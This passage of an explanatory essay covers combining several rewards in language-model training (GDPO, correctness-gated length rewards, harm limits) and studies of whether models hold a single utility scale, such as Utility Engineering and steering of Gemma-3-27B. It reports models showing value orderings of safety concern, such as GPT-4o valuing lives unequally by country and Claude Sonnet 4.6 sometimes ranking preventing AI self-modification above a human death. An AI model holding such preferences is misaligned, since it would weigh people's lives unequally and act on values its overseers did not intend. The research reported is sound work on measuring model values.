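Both methods made answers much shorter but lost some accuracy. GDPO lost less, though not on every set of problems. For example, GRPO was slightly more accurate on an easier set (94.1% against 93.9%).

Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Length is much easier to control than correctness, so the model kept earning the length reward even at the lower weights. A reward's weight in training therefore does not reliably predict how much the finished model will favour that goal.

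Making the length reward depend on correctness worked better. If we add the two rewards, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2. The total is still a single number, but the model no longer earns anything for a short wrong answer. However, more answers ran over the length limit.

Adding a third reward can similarly worsen results on another goal. When Liu and colleagues also rewarded code that ran without errors, the share of programs with errors on one benchmark fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of test cases that the programs passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. On another benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, with almost no drop in the share of test cases passed.

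Other developers have since used GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to a system that searches for information. *APE* (2026) applies it to a system that improves prompts for making images, in which another model scores separate test points.

### Limits, and weights that users choose

Designers sometimes want to limit a harm, not put a price on it. They can set a maximum average level of harm and let training adjust the weight in

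training signal = helpfulness − weight × harm.

The weight on harm rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. The two scores are still added together, but the limit determines how much one counts against the other. Many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones, as with the delivery drone's limit on average risk.

A system can also combine the rewards when someone uses it, instead of during training. It could write several answers, score each for helpfulness and safety, and return the best one under the user's weights. As with the two job candidates, changing the weights can change which option scores highest, so this method could satisfy both groups of annotators in the burn example. But writing several answers takes more computation, and the system can only choose among the answers it has written. A developer who lets users set the weights may also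 have to stop them from setting the safety weight to zero.

### A separate learner for each need

These methods all train one network, but an earlier approach gave each reward its own learner. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several internal quantities, like hunger and thirst in an animal, near their set points. Some agents had a single learner and one measure of how well they were meeting all their needs. Others had a separate learner for each need, which estimated how much each action would help with that need. These agents added up the learners' estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total.

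The agents with separate learners kept their needs in balance much better, especially when the environment changed or the number of needs grew. They also explored more without being instructed to, because an urgent need could lead an agent to places it would not have visited for its other needs. But each agent added its learners' estimates together before each action, so the experiment shows that learning separately helps, but not that choosing without a common scale does.

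These were small networks in simple simulated worlds. The language-model methods of 2026 use only part of the idea, since they keep the rewards separate but train a single learner on all of them.

### Fitting one utility function to a language model

A model trained on one reward need not value outcomes on one scale, and a model trained on several might. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a scale by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

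P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

A single utility function predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triplets of outcomes. Disturbingly, the utilities also suggested that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

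Such a rate can exaggerate a weak preference. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. If a is only 0.2 for two countries, the number of lives hardly affects utility. A difference of 0.46 between the countries' utilities for the same number of lives then implies an exchange rate of ten to one. With the variances above, a model would show that difference if it favoured one country in just 68% of choices between equal numbers of lives. People with protected values can be similarly insensitive to quantity, so calculating a price from their answers would be just as risky.

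### Does the scale survive a change of question?

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or relabelled the options. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results depend heavily on which answers are allowed. GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair of countries when they gave it that option, but again valued lives unequally when they removed it.

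The forced choices may still be informative. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express indifference by always answering "A", and they asked each question in both orders so that such answers would cancel out. A ranking that remains after this correction suggests that the model has at least a slight leaning, though it might not act on that leaning if it could decline to choose.

A model's preferences also depend on the task in which a choice appears. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same (average correlation 0.96), but about 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The study also calculated an exchange rate between pairs of outcomes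 by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. These rates are unstable when the divisor is close to zero, though using the median limits this problem.

Some changes affected choices that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. With no added context, it did so for none of them. In a related experiment on one model's views of countries, changing the wording had much less effect than changing the writing task. But a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

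A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models. They asked for the most that person would pay for each option and for the price difference that would leave the person indifferent between two options. Someone who would pay up to $500 for one hotel room and $400 for another at the same listed price should be indifferent between them once the first costs $100 more. The two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and favoured opposite options in 2% to 13%.

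These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result does not show that they lack a scale of their own. Developers who use language models to score answers still have reason to be cautious, because the scores may depend on how they ask for them.

Coherence seems to increase with capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found this in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend across different ways of framing a decision.

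### From "as if" to a mechanism

When a utility function predicts a model's choices, we know only that the model chooses as if it had one. If the utilities also work as goals, they should affect what the model does in other situations. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

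Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of the time, so the models doing the work could have done better. They did worse work for an obviously harmful cause than for no cause, so they did not ignore the consequences entirely. The result does not rule out an internal scale, because a model could rank outcomes and still work equally hard for each, as a conscientious translator might for every client. But it shows that utilities measured in one kind of choice may not guide another kind of behaviour.

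Researchers can look for a scale more directly inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the fitted utilities from models' internal activity, with greater accuracy in larger models. As with brain decoding, accurate prediction does not show that the model uses the information. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the activity and observed what happened to the choices.

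The researchers first found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, that predicted which tasks it would choose. Predictions for a topic left out of the data used to find the direction still correlated at 0.83 with the utilities fitted to the model's choices, so the direction seems to be shared across topics. They then pushed the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task the opposite way. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

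This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to choices, and it resembles the experiments in which electrically stimulating the OFC changed which juice monkeys chose. However, the direction behaves more like a signal of goal value than a store of fixed worth. It normally gave harmless tasks higher values than harmful ones, but it did the reverse when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

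The evidence for a common currency is incomplete. Gilg and colleagues tested choices between tasks, not between things as unlike as money and lives, and a method designed to find one number can miss attributes that the network represents separately. A stricter test would use unlike options that a model chooses equally often. If the options share a scale, they should have the same value along this direction, and equal pushes should change the choices equally. Comparing the results for two copies of a model, one trained on summed rewards and the other on separately normalised ones, would show whether the way developers combine rewards affects how the model represents value.
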